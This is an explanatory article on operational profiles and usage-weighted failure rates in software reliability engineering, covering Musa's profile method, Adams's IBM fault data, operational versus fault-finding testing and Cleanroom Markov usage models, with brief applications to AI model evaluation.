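# Operational profiles and usage-weighted failure rates for AI systems

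## What is an operational profile, and why does reliability depend on it?

An operational profile lists the kinds of use a system gets in the field, with the probability of each. Software engineers use it to choose tests, and they need it to estimate from the test results how often the system will fail in service. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, introduced the idea with two co-authors in a 1987 book. Musa explained in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that they wanted to make testing as realistic as possible so that reliability measurements would be realistic too.

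The American National Standards Institute defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment, a definition that *Software Reliability Theory* repeats. The operational profile is part of the specified environment. If the environment changes, the probability can change too, even if the code stays the same.

### Demands, failures and conditions

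A *demand* is one bounded occasion on which the system must deliver its service, such as a click on a word processor's save button or a withdrawal at a cash machine. The assessor decides where a demand begins and ends, and must state that choice, because a program that fails once in a thousand keystrokes is much less reliable than one that fails once in a thousand documents. For interactive programs, *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) treats a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a standard reset state, as a single test.

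A *failure* occurs when the system does not deliver the required service on a demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue for defining failure by its effect on the user. On their definition, a word processor has failed if it answers a command with an unexpected change to the text, or corrupts a stored file, regardless of what its written specification covers. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, point out that a correct answer can also be a failure if it comes too late. A *fault* is a defect in the code that produces failures on certain inputs, and it may remain there for years without causing one if those inputs don't occur.

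An *oracle* is the procedure a person or program uses to decide whether an output counts as a failure. For the save button, a tester might reopen the file and compare it with the text that was on the screen. Oracles can miss failures and flag acceptable results, so Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the judgement about it.

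Nobody can list every possible demand, so assessors group demands into classes called *conditions*, such as "saving a long document to a network drive". The conditions must form a partition, meaning that each demand falls into exactly one of them. Assessors can otherwise define the conditions as they choose, but some choices are more useful than others. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the method to groups of AI agents, defines conditions by features that predict difficulty, so that the demands within each condition are about equally hard.

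The operational profile attaches a probability to each condition. RIT's *Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of course slides, has rough usage counts for a word processor. Dividing each count by the session's total of 2,133 operations gives a profile:

| Operation | Times per session | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Insert text | 1,000 | 46.9% |
| Check spelling | 1,000 | 46.9% |
| Repaginate | 100 | 4.7% |
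| Save file | 25 | 1.2% |
| Cut and paste | 6 | 0.3% |
| Open file | 1 | 0.05% |
| Close file | 1 | 0.05% |

An operational profile records only how often each operation is used. Saving is a small share of use, but a failed save may lose the user a day's work, while a failed repagination does almost no harm. Engineers who care about consequences sort failures into severity classes and estimate a failure rate for each class.

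For a system that responds to separate demands, the failure rate is the probability that it fails on the next demand. Safety engineers call this the *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd. (Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, the term covers only dangerous failures.) *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Some reactor protection systems have to meet a pfd of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands.

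For a system that runs continuously, such as a telephone exchange, a more natural measure is *failure intensity*, the number of failures per hour of operation or per natural unit such as a call or transaction. RIT gives a sample claim of at most 4 failures per 100,000 hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the probability of t hours without one is e^(−λt), so at 4 failures per 100,000 hours, the probability of 1,000 hours without failure is about 96%. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight instead of per hour for flight-control software, because its safety-related failures are most probable at take-off and landing.

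### One program, two reliabilities

Write pᵢ for the probability that a demand belongs to condition i, and qᵢ for the probability that a demand from condition i fails. The overall failure rate Q, the probability that the next demand in the field fails, is then

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

This is the law of total probability. The next demand must come from some condition, and each condition's failure rate is weighted by how often that condition occurs.

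Take an invented invoicing program with two conditions. It fails on 1 domestic invoice in 1,000 (q₁ = 0.001) and on 1 foreign-currency invoice in 20 (q₂ = 0.05). A corner shop sends 95% of its invoices to domestic customers:

Q = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345, about 1 failure in 290 invoices.

An exporter runs the same program, but 60% of its invoices are in foreign currency:

Q = 0.40 × 0.001 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.0304, about 1 failure in 33.

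The exporter's failure rate is almost nine times the shop's. If failures are independent, the shop has a 71% chance of processing 100 invoices without a failure, and the exporter has less than a 5% chance. The program's reliability therefore depends on the user's operational profile. If the two conditions had the same failure rate, the profile would drop out of the sum and both users would get the same result. The more the qᵢ differ, the more the profile matters.

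Real software behaves this way too, and Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. The example simplifies practice by giving both firms the same q₂. If the exporter's foreign invoices are longer or use less common currencies than the shop's, q₂ also differs between them. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure, as Zhao notes, and then even identical demands yield different failure rates.

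When an AI model's error rate differs widely between conditions, a single average describes only users who share the test's mix of conditions. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. At those rates, a user with nine questions in ten of the first kind would see errors about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would see them about 41% of the time.

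### Why a deterministic program needs probabilities

In *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, Cobb and Mills (1990) list as a myth the idea that statistics cannot apply to software because software is deterministic. If a conventional invoicing program fails on a particular invoice, it will fail on that invoice again tomorrow, provided the rest of its state is the same. It therefore seems odd to say that the program fails with probability 0.05.

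The use of software is random, so an assessor does not know which inputs will arrive. Littlewood and Strigini add a second source of uncertainty, which is that the assessor does not know which inputs will cause a failure. (Anyone who did know could fix the fault.) Either uncertainty alone would be enough reason to express reliability as a probability, and in practice the assessor has both.

For a deterministic program with a fixed starting state, each demand either always fails or never fails, so its failure rate is 1 or 0. The overall failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of the demands that fail. A failure rate of 0.05 for foreign-currency invoices therefore means that an incoming foreign-currency invoice has a 5% chance of being one that fails. So the failure rate depends on usage even within a single condition.

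Testing every possible input would remove the uncertainty about faults, but all except trivial programs have far too many input combinations. Testers also cannot assume that an untested input will work because similar ones did. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes can be fairly sure it will hold nine, but Musa and Ackerman observe that in software, an input that works may differ from one that fails by a single bit among thousands.

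### Adams's faults and the trouble with counting them

If every fault caused failures equally often, one could skip the profile and count faults. Edward Adams of IBM published the data that did most to discredit this idea, in 1984. Adams had examined the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used software products over several years and estimated how often each fault would surface for a user. Cobb and Mills reprint the results in eight classes; averaged over the nine products, they are:

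| Mean time between failures from one fault (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults surfaced about once in 5,000 years of use. Customers encountered them only because the customer base was so large. A thousand installations together accumulate 5,000 years of use in five years.

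The last column follows from the other two. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults in these proportions and their failure rates add. The 334 rarest faults together cause 334 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.07 failures a year, and the four most active cause 4 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 2.5. All eight classes together cause about 8.4. Repairing all 334 of the rarest faults would therefore remove a third of the faults but less than 1% of the failures, while repairing only the four most active would remove 30% of the failures. Fault counts can also mislead when comparing programs. A program with a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years fails about once in 50 years, a tenth as often as a program with a single fault that causes a failure once in five years.

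Repairing a rare fault may do harm. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most failures to faults that programmers had introduced while trying to fix something else.

It is also unclear whether faults can be counted. Frankl and colleagues point out that programmers identify a fault by the change that made the failure go away, so a different team given the same program might make different changes and count a different number of faults. Failures are easier to identify because they are events a user can observe.

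The pattern in Adams's figures varies little across the nine products (the rarest class holds between 31% and 34% of the faults in each), but all nine came from one company and one era of computing. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but adds that it is still one of the few public ones to record usage, which IBM tracked because it charged customers by machine use. The exact percentages may well not apply to other software, but the case against counting faults depends only on some faults surfacing far more often than others. The rate of "once in 5,000 years" also depended on how IBM's customers used the software, as well as on the code. A firm whose daily work ran through the faulty routine would have met the same fault much sooner.

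### Testing to find faults and testing to measure reliability

Testers have two goals that call for different tests. In *fault-finding testing*, they pick demands that are likely to expose failures, such as empty fields, enormous numbers or a date at the end of February. In *operational testing*, they draw demands at random, in proportion to how often they occur in use, and wait for failures to occur. Zhao compares fault-finding testing to driving practice, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner gets wrong, and operational testing to the driving exam.

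Operational testing supports a claim about Q. If the draws follow the operational profile, the oracle is accurate, the demands are independent and the program stays the same, then the proportion of failed tests estimates the overall failure rate, and standard statistics give an interval around it. This can take many tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³ requires about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. Keeping the program the same can matter as well, because the British nuclear industry treats a changed program as a new one, whose reliability must be shown from scratch.

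Randomly sampling ordinary use is a poor way to find rare, disastrous failures. A failure that occurs once in a million demands will almost certainly not appear among 4,600 of them. Hamlet and Taylor argue in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) that only tests designed to find such failures can deal with them.

Fault-finding tests can show that a fault exists and help a programmer to locate it, but their pass rate is a poor guide to how often the program will fail in use. Suppose the testers of the invoicing program choose half their invoices in foreign currency because they suspect trouble there. They would expect 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.55% of the tests to fail, which is not the correct failure rate for either the shop or the exporter. If they picked typical invoices within each condition and kept the results separate, they can still calculate the correct Q for either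 firm by weighting the results with that firm's profile. If they picked the foreign invoices they thought most likely to cause failures, their estimate of q₂ will be too high, and no weighting of the two conditions will correct it. Hamlet and Taylor also see no reason to think that, once programmers have repaired everything a set of fault-finding tests exposed, passing those tests means anything further.

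Researchers disagree about which kind of testing leaves software more reliable. Cobb and Mills used Adams's data to argue that testing by usage raises the mean time to failure 21 times as effectively as coverage testing, which aims to exercise every path through the code. Their calculation assumes that coverage tests are as likely to hit a rare fault as a frequent one, but a tester with good hunches should hit frequent faults more often. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches in mathematical models and found cases where each works better. Fault-finding works well when the tester's suspicions point to faults that matter in use, but it wastes effort when they lead to faults that each cause a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of use.

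Most projects need both kinds of evidence. Musa and Ackerman described two functions of system testing: establishing whether the software is good enough to pass on, and improving it by finding and removing faults. To judge whether it was good enough, they had testers select cases in proportion to the frequencies in the operational profile, so someone had to work out those frequencies before testing began.

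## How did Musa build operational profiles and test with them?

In 1993, Musa set out a procedure for building an operational profile in the magazine *IEEE Software*. It begins with the organisations that buy a system and ends with the tasks its code carries out. There are five profiles, and each divides up the one before:

1. The *customer profile* lists groups of customers who use the system in similar ways, with each group's share of use.
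2. The *user profile* divides each customer group by the jobs people do, such as sales clerk or system administrator.
3. The *system-mode profile* separates periods or states in which people use the system differently, such as normal trading and year-end closing.
4. The *functional profile* lists the tasks users want done. Engineers can write it from the requirements, before anyone has designed the program.
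5. The *operational profile* lists the tasks as the finished system performs them. One function becomes several operations if the code handles some cases differently from others.

The invoicing program shows how the probabilities multiply. All the shares below are invented:

| Profile | Share of the level above | Corner shops | Exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | This group's share of all use | 70% | 30% |
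| User | Use by sales staff | 90% | 80% |
| System mode | Use in normal trading | 95% | 95% |
| Functional | Issuing an invoice | 70% | 70% |
| Operational | Invoice in foreign currency | 5% | 60% |

Multiplying down the columns gives 2.1% for the shops and 9.6% for the exporters. If nobody else issues foreign invoices, the operation "issue a foreign-currency invoice" has a probability of 11.7%. A team that had studied only corner shops would have estimated 3%. A project can skip any step that makes no difference, such as the customer profile when there is only one customer.

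*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams and Musa, 2014) describes a shorter version that goes almost directly to the operations. The team first identifies everyone and everything that can start an operation, including other systems and the system itself. It then lists the operations that each can start and has an expert check the list. As a rough guide, two operations should differ by more than 100 lines of code, so that testing each has a good chance of exposing different faults. Most systems have between 20 and several hundred operations. These operations are the conditions of the profile, and one run of an operation is a demand.

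### From occurrence rates to probabilities

The team next finds each operation's occurrence rate, the number of times it occurs per hour of running the system. The team then divides each rate by the sum of all the rates to get that operation's probability, as with the word processor's counts.

Williams and Musa advise looking first at system logs and at field data from an earlier release or a similar system. Engineers can also ask the marketing department or read the business case, since a company rarely approves a product without estimating how much customers will use it. If there are no data, the team has to estimate, either by giving a group of rare operations equal probabilities or by using the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. Programmers can also add code that records which operations run, so that the team has better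 figures for the next release.

### Fone Follower

Musa's main teaching example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Subscribers enter the phone numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the service forwards their voice calls and faxes. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if they have one, and then voice mail.

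The probabilities below come from Musa's *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (1999). The last column shows 500 test cases divided in the same proportions.

| Operation | Probability | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 90 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 75 |
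| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 | 60 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 | 50 |
| Phone number entry | 0.10 | 50 |
| Audit a section of the number database | 0.009 | 4.5 |
| Add subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Delete subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

The budget of 500 test cases comes from Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. The article gives fax calls 17% of the cases, or 85, instead of 75. Three operations are allotted less than one test case each. Williams and Musa's rule is to run every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and non-critical, so hardware recovery gets a test.

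Williams and Musa justify splitting test time in proportion to use with a calculation. Operation A makes up 90% of use and operation B 10%. Each has ten faults, every fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. Spending five hours on each leaves five faults in both, or 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults weighted by use. Spending nine hours on A and one on B leaves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. On the same assumptions, spending all ten hours on A would leave only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the proportional split isn't the best possible. But it does ensure that B gets tested, which matters if the team is wrong about how many faults B has.

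To write test cases, testers divide the inputs of each operation into *equivalence classes*, sets of values that the program processes differently from those in other classes. For a fax call, one input is the number the service forwards the fax to, and one class is "local calling area". Testers choose among the classes with equal probability and then pick a specific value from the chosen class.

The tests come in three types. *Feature tests* run each new test case alone. *Load tests* then run the cases together, at random times, so that they interact as they would in the field. *Regression tests* repeat some or all of the feature tests after a significant change to the program, to check whether the change has broken something. In the load tests, a controller chooses each operation at random according to the profile. One way to do this is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and compare it with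 the running total of the probabilities. In the table, the first three operations cover the range from 0 to 0.52 and fax calls cover the range from 0.52 to 0.67, so a draw of 0.60 produces a fax call.

### Deciding when to release

Before testing, the team sets a *failure intensity objective*, the highest failure intensity it will accept in the released product. Musa bases it on customer satisfaction surveys and on competing products. In Williams and Musa's version of the example, the objective is 200 failures per million calls. It covers the whole service because customers don't care which component caused a failure. The team therefore subtracts the failures it expects from components it did not build: 95 for the telephone network, 4 for the operating system and 1 for the hardware. That leaves 100 per million calls for the Fone Follower software.

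As testers find failures and programmers repair the faults, a statistical program estimates the current failure intensity from when the failures occurred. The team divides the estimate by the objective and plots the ratio. Fone Follower's ratio was close to 16 early in system test, which Musa considered quite normal. With an objective of 100 failures per million calls, that would be about 1,600 failures per million calls.

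In theory the product is ready when the ratio falls to 1. Musa waited until it fell to 0.5, to allow for error in the estimate, and also required the team to have removed the faults behind any outstanding severe failures. If the deadline is near and the ratio is still well above 0.5, StickyMinds lists three options: postpone some features, change the objectives or work longer hours.

A team that buys software from a supplier may only need to decide whether to accept or reject it. In Musa's example, the objective is 4 failures per million calls, the same as the allowance for the operating system. Failures occurred after 187,500, 312,500 and 1,250,000 calls. Software that only just met the objective would average 0.75, 1.25 and 5 failures by those points. Musa plotted each failure on a chart with regions marked "reject", "continue" and "accept". The first two fell in "continue", because there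 was too little evidence to decide, and the third fell in "accept". The boundaries depend on how much risk of a wrong decision the team is willing to take.

### Operations that are rare but critical

Fone Follower recovers from a hardware failure only once in a million operations. Even if the recovery never worked, it would add only about one failure per million calls, and the software could still easily meet its objective of 100 failures per million. Yet a failed recovery might cut off every subscriber. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) make a similar point about telephone switches in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency. A modest target may be enough for the loss of single calls, but the loss of the whole switch needs a much stricter one, partly because it would block emergency calls.

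A team can give critical operations a separate profile and objective and test them on their own, or it can keep one profile and run the critical operations more often than the profile requires. Musa's test controller allows these extra runs, and it also adjusts how often it runs operations carried over from an earlier release.

Extra tests distort the overall result unless the team corrects for them. Suppose testers make hardware recovery 10% of the test runs. It fails one time in ten, and the other operations fail one time in 10,000. The proportion of failed runs is then

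0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101, about 1 in 99.

In the field, the overall failure rate is

0.000001 × 0.1 + 0.999999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001, about 1 in 10,000.

The uncorrected figure is a hundred times too high. It would be too low if the extra tests had gone to an operation that hardly ever fails. Weighting each operation's failure rate by that operation's probability in the field corrects this, as with the invoicing program. Readers can learn almost nothing about recovery from even the corrected figure, so the team should report recovery's failure rate separately.

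Changing the mix of tests partway through can also mislead testers. Fone Follower's ratio rose sharply twice during testing, and Musa writes that common causes of such rises are changes to the system or to the probabilities with which testers select operations. A team that suddenly added many recovery tests might think its software was getting worse.

### What did users of the method find?

The best-known results come from AT&T's International Definity PBX, a telephone exchange used within a company. Strigini and Littlewood relay Musa's comparison of one major release with the previous one. Customer-reported problems and maintenance costs both fell by a factor of ten, system testing took half as long, and introducing the product took 30% less time. About 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of use, and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures, so testing the most-used operations first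 improved reliability quickly.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the profile. *A software reliability engineering success story* (Jensen, 1995) describes operational-profile testing as one of several quality initiatives at Definity over five years. Another was incremental development, in which programmers build and test a product in stages. No comparable project made the other changes without the profile.

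Strigini and Littlewood also describe an experiment at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that compared three approaches to testing. The two that used operational testing to decide whether to accept the software took about half the testing effort of the traditional approach. The experiment covered only two projects per approach, and one approach also greatly reduced testing by the developers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the profile either.

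*Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), from Bell Labs, describes a large industrial system that engineers tested according to its operational profile. In a customer beta test, the system's reliability differed from the prediction. The engineers attributed this to differences between their profile and how customers used the system, so they changed their system testing.

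### Is a profile worth the effort if it is partly guesswork?

At Definity, building the profile took more effort than any other part of the method. According to Strigini and Littlewood, Musa estimated this effort at between a person-week and a person-year, depending on the project. An average project, with ten developers over 18 months, needed about two person-months, or roughly 1% of the developers' time. Williams and Musa estimate half a staff hour per operation, so a list of 200 operations would take about 100 staff hours.

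Good usage data can be hard to obtain. *Building Usage Profiles Using Deep Neural Nets* (2017) notes that customers are reluctant to turn on logging in working systems because it may slow them down, make them unstable or expose private data. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026), which covers microservices (small programs that together provide a larger service), finds that random testers most often have a requirements document but no usage information.

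A new product has no past use to measure. Sandfoss and Meyer (1997), in *Input requirements needed to produce an operational profile*, had this problem with an AT&T system for managing network hardware, so they worked out its operating modes from the system requirements. In the StickyMinds article, Musa says that the business side of a company usually has more data than its engineers realise, and that a profile with errors is far better than none.

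That reply is convincing for deciding where to look for faults, because it makes little difference whether fax calls get 75 or 85 of the 500 test cases. It is less convincing for predicting a failure rate. Strigini and Littlewood accept that rough profiles can guide improvement, but warn that errors in a profile can in theory make a reliability estimate wrong by any amount. They add that some researchers believe the errors likely in practice do little harm (Musa published a study of the question in 1994), but in 1997 testers had too little experience to know in advance which approximations were safe.

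### How well does operational testing find faults?

Operational testing finds frequent failures first and is slow to find the rest. Strigini and Littlewood illustrate this with data that Musa collected at Bell Labs while testers ran a program and programmers fixed each fault that appeared. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running time, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Running time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure had less than quadrupled.

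Frankl and colleagues worked out when fault-finding tests would do better. In their simplest model, a program has one *failure region*, a set of inputs that all fail and that a single repair would fix. A demand in the field falls in the region with probability q, and a fault-finding test hits it with probability d. If testers notice every failure and programmers repair it perfectly, the expected failure rate after T tests is

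q(1 − q)^T with operational testing, and q(1 − d)^T with fault-finding testing.

Fault-finding testing is therefore better whenever d is greater than q. If q is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 operational tests have a 90% chance of missing the region, while 1,000 fault-finding tests that hit it one time in 100 would almost certainly find it. If each fault-finding test costs ten times as much as an operational test, however, fault-finding testing is better for the same budget only when d is more than about ten times q.

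When a program has several failure regions, the tests that produce the most failures may not give the most reliable program. Suppose one region causes a failure once in 1,000 demands and another once in a million. A tester aims at the rarer region and hits it with 5% of tests, but never tries inputs from the other. After 1,000 tests, this tester has almost certainly found the rarer fault, but the program still fails about once in 1,000 demands. With 1,000 operational tests, there is a 63% chance of finding the more common region, and the expected failure rate falls to about 1 in 2,700.

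Like Hamlet and Taylor, Frankl and colleagues conclude that only tests designed to find faults have any chance of improving software that must almost never fail, though even these tests may find none.

These results are about models, and only evidence from real testing can show how often testers' hunches are good enough. In 1998, Frankl and colleagues described the experimental evidence as inconclusive and said that only a small minority of companies used operational testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which is about self-driving cars, says research shows that operational testing may find more bugs than tests aimed at particular targets. In *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (2013), Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo use both kinds of test to improve reliability in the field.

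### What does a list of operations leave out?

Gittens, Lutfiyya and Bauer argued in 2004 that a list of operations and their probabilities is usually too limited to represent how people use industrial software. For example, a database search may work on a thousand records and fail on a hundred million. Their extended profile therefore also describes the values that users enter and how the system is set up, including the data it stores.

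*Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) describes how Musa's colleagues at AT&T split the operational profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile. Customers varied so much that testers needed to represent them with a manageable set of test environments that still resembled real customers closely enough for the results to be useful.

The objection about data is harder to answer, because Musa's testers chose among equivalence classes with equal probability. Suppose Fone Follower's users send 90% of their faxes to local numbers, 9% to long-distance numbers and 1% abroad, and that only the faxes sent abroad fail, one time in 20. The true failure rate for fax calls is 0.05%, but testers who tried the three classes equally would measure 1.7% on average, more than thirty times as much. They could correct this by treating the three kinds of fax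 as separate operations with their own probabilities, but then they would have more probabilities to estimate.

Engineers have made these choices in many ways. *Software testing with an operational profile* (2014), a survey by Smidts and colleagues, classifies profiles by their features, where they set the software's boundary, what they depend on (such as the code or the field of use), and when and how engineers develop them. Two teams can both say that they tested to an operational profile and mean different things, so a reliability figure needs to come with a description of the profile used.

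Musa's profile gives the probability of each operation but not the order in which people perform them. Cleanroom testers represent that order with a Markov chain.

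## How does Cleanroom test software on sequences of use?

Cleanroom is a software development method that Harlan Mills introduced at IBM. He took the name from the hardware industry, to suggest keeping errors out instead of removing them later. *Zero-Defect Software* (Mills, 1993) divides the work among three teams. Specification engineers define exactly what the software must do and how people will use it, and split the software into increments. Developers write each increment and check it by mathematical argument, without running or even compiling it. Certifiers then test the growing system on randomly generated uses and estimate how often it will fail. They report any failures to the developers instead of debugging the code themselves.

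The developers check their code in a group review. *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (Linger, 1993) lists the questions they must answer for each piece of code. An "if" statement has two, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false. A loop has three, including whether it always ends. Every member of the team must agree on every answer.

The simplest Cleanroom tests are random draws from an operational profile like Musa's, as in Linger's example of a program with four commands. Each draw is independent of the ones before it, but real users' choices depend on what they have just done. Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, give the example of a menu whose "print report" option does nothing until the user has selected a project. They therefore generate tests from a *usage model*, a Markov chain that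 gives, for each state of use, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the user got there.

### A usage model for the invoicing program

Suppose the invoicing program has a menu, an editing screen, a preview screen and a sending screen. With invented probabilities, its usage model is:

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| Menu | Edit 75%, Exit 25% |
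| Edit | Preview 80%, Menu 20% |
| Preview | Edit 50%, Send 50% |
| Send | Menu 100% |
| Exit | Session ends |

To generate a test, the tester starts at Menu and chooses each next state with a random number from 0 to 99, much as Musa's controller chose operations (at Menu, 0 to 74 means Edit). The draws 31, 62, 18, 47, 73 and 90 produce this session:

Menu → Edit → Preview → Edit → Preview → Send → Menu → Exit

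Send always leads to Menu, so that step needs no random draw. The user previews an invoice, goes back to correct it, previews it again, sends it and leaves. Multiplying the probabilities along this path shows that 3% of sessions follow it exactly.

The average number of visits to each state follows from the table. Every session reaches Exit once, and a quarter of the visits to Menu lead there, so an average session visits Menu four times. For the other states:

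- Edit = 0.75 × Menu + 0.5 × Preview
- Preview = 0.8 × Edit
- Send = 0.5 × Preview

Putting the second equation into the first gives Edit = 3 + 0.4 × Edit, so Edit = 5. Preview is then 4 and Send is 2.

| State | Visits per session | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | 4 | 25% |
| Edit | 5 | 31.25% |
| Preview | 4 | 25% |
| Send | 2 | 12.5% |
| Exit | 1 | 6.25% |

An average session takes 15 steps from Menu to Exit. The shares are based on visits, so they equal shares of time only if visits to every state last equally long.

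The last column is an operational profile. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, point out that many sets of transition probabilities can produce the same profile. A tester who knows only the profile therefore can't recover the order in which people do things.

### What testers can learn before running a test

The usage model comes from the specification, so testers can do these calculations before anyone has written code. They can first use the results to check the model against what they know about users. This model implies that people send an average of two invoices per session and send none in a third of sessions. If the firm's records show an average of five, the model's probabilities are wrong.

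Testers can also estimate how long testing will take. For their menu program, Whittaker and Thomason calculated an average session of 20.1 steps, with a standard deviation of 15.8. At five seconds a step, they expected to visit every state in 21 minutes and use every transition in 63 minutes. These times appear to be the average waits for the rarest state and the rarest transition. Covering all the states or all the transitions takes longer, and Poore and Trammell suggest estimating that time by simulation.

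The model also shows which states random testing will rarely reach. If one visit to Menu in 1,000 led to a "restore backup" screen, testers would need about 250 sessions, on average, to see it once, so they might prefer to test it separately.

### Recording failures in a second chain

Whittaker and Thomason record the results in another Markov chain, the *testing chain*. It starts with the same states as the usage model, but with a count of zero on every transition. Each time a test makes a transition, the testers add one to that transition's count. When the program fails, they add a new state for that failure, which leads to the next state in the test if the program can continue, or to the end of the session if it has crashed.

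Dividing the counts by their totals turns them into probabilities. The reliability, R, is then the probability of getting from the start of a session to the end without entering a failure state. Suppose testers of the invoicing program run 100 sessions that happen to match the usage model exactly. They try to send 200 invoices, and two attempts fail without crashing the program. The chain then leads from Send to a failure state 1% of the time, and solving it gives R ≈ 0.98. About one session in 51 would contain a failure. Testers can also calculate the average number of steps between failures, which is about 800 here.

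After a repair, the testers start a new chain, because the old results describe a different program. They may also keep a running chain across all versions to study how well the development process is working. An earlier dissertation, *Markov chain techniques for software testing and reliability analysis* (Whittaker, 1992), added a third chain to predict future quality.

R's weakness is that it equals 1 if no test has failed, even after a single session. Whittaker and Thomason say that R becomes more credible as the testing chain approaches the usage model, and they do not offer their method as a complete reliability model. Poore and Trammell recommend other statistical methods for software that has passed every test.

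### When do the testers stop?

If the program never fails, the proportions in the testing chain will gradually approach the probabilities in the usage model. Whittaker and Thomason measure the remaining difference with

D = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ log₂(uᵢⱼ ÷ tᵢⱼ),

where wᵢ is the long-run share of state i, uᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j in the usage model, and tᵢⱼ is the same probability in the testing chain. D is zero only if the two chains match. Testers can't calculate it until every transition in the usage model has occurred at least once. In one test of a graphical interface, that took 29 sessions.

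The testers stop when D has fallen below a threshold they chose in advance and has changed little for some time. Failures delay stopping because they add to D. In the invoicing example, the probability of moving from Send to Menu is 1 in the usage model but 0.99 in the testing chain. This difference alone adds 0.125 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0018 to D. If the next 800 invoices go out without a failure, the contribution drops to about 0.0004.

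A small D means that the tests resemble the expected use, but the program may still not be reliable enough. For a five-state model, D might stabilize after 300 sessions, but 300 independent sessions without a failure only show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about 1.5% of sessions fail. A team that needs a failure rate of one in 10,000 would have to test for much longer. According to Poore and Trammell, IBM's storage division, which has used Markov usage models since 1992, requires both a high reliability estimate and close agreement between the chains.

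### What happened on Cleanroom projects?

Linger reports results from projects totalling more than half a million lines of code. These are some of them:

| Project | Thousands of lines | Errors found in testing, per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| NASA satellite control, projects 2 and 3 | 170 | 4.2 |
| IBM system product | 107 | 2.6 |
| IBM COBOL Structuring Facility | 85 (52 new or changed) | 3.4 |
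| NASA satellite control, project 1 | 40 | 4.5 |
| IBM helicopter flight control | 33 | 2.3 |
| IBM printer application, first increment | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Martin Marietta documentation system | 1.8 | 0 |

The average over all the projects was 3.3 errors per thousand lines, counted from when the code was first run. Linger gives 30 to 50 as the usual figure for traditional software at that stage.

These figures are good evidence that the developers' reviews worked. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) had reached a similar conclusion from three early projects: human checking, though fallible, could replace debugging before system test. But the figures are weak evidence about usage testing, because they count the errors present when it began. Mills himself also considered fault counts a poor guide to reliability.

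A few results come closer to measuring reliability in use. The COBOL Structuring Facility, which reorganises old COBOL programs, had 0.1 errors per thousand lines after its release. Cobb and Mills list a 12,000-line research project for which certifiers ran 989 test cases, found 36 failures and certified a reliability of 0.9978. Mills reports that the first increment of the helicopter project needed 27 corrections when certifiers first tested it, but only one when they tested it with the second increment and two when they added the third.

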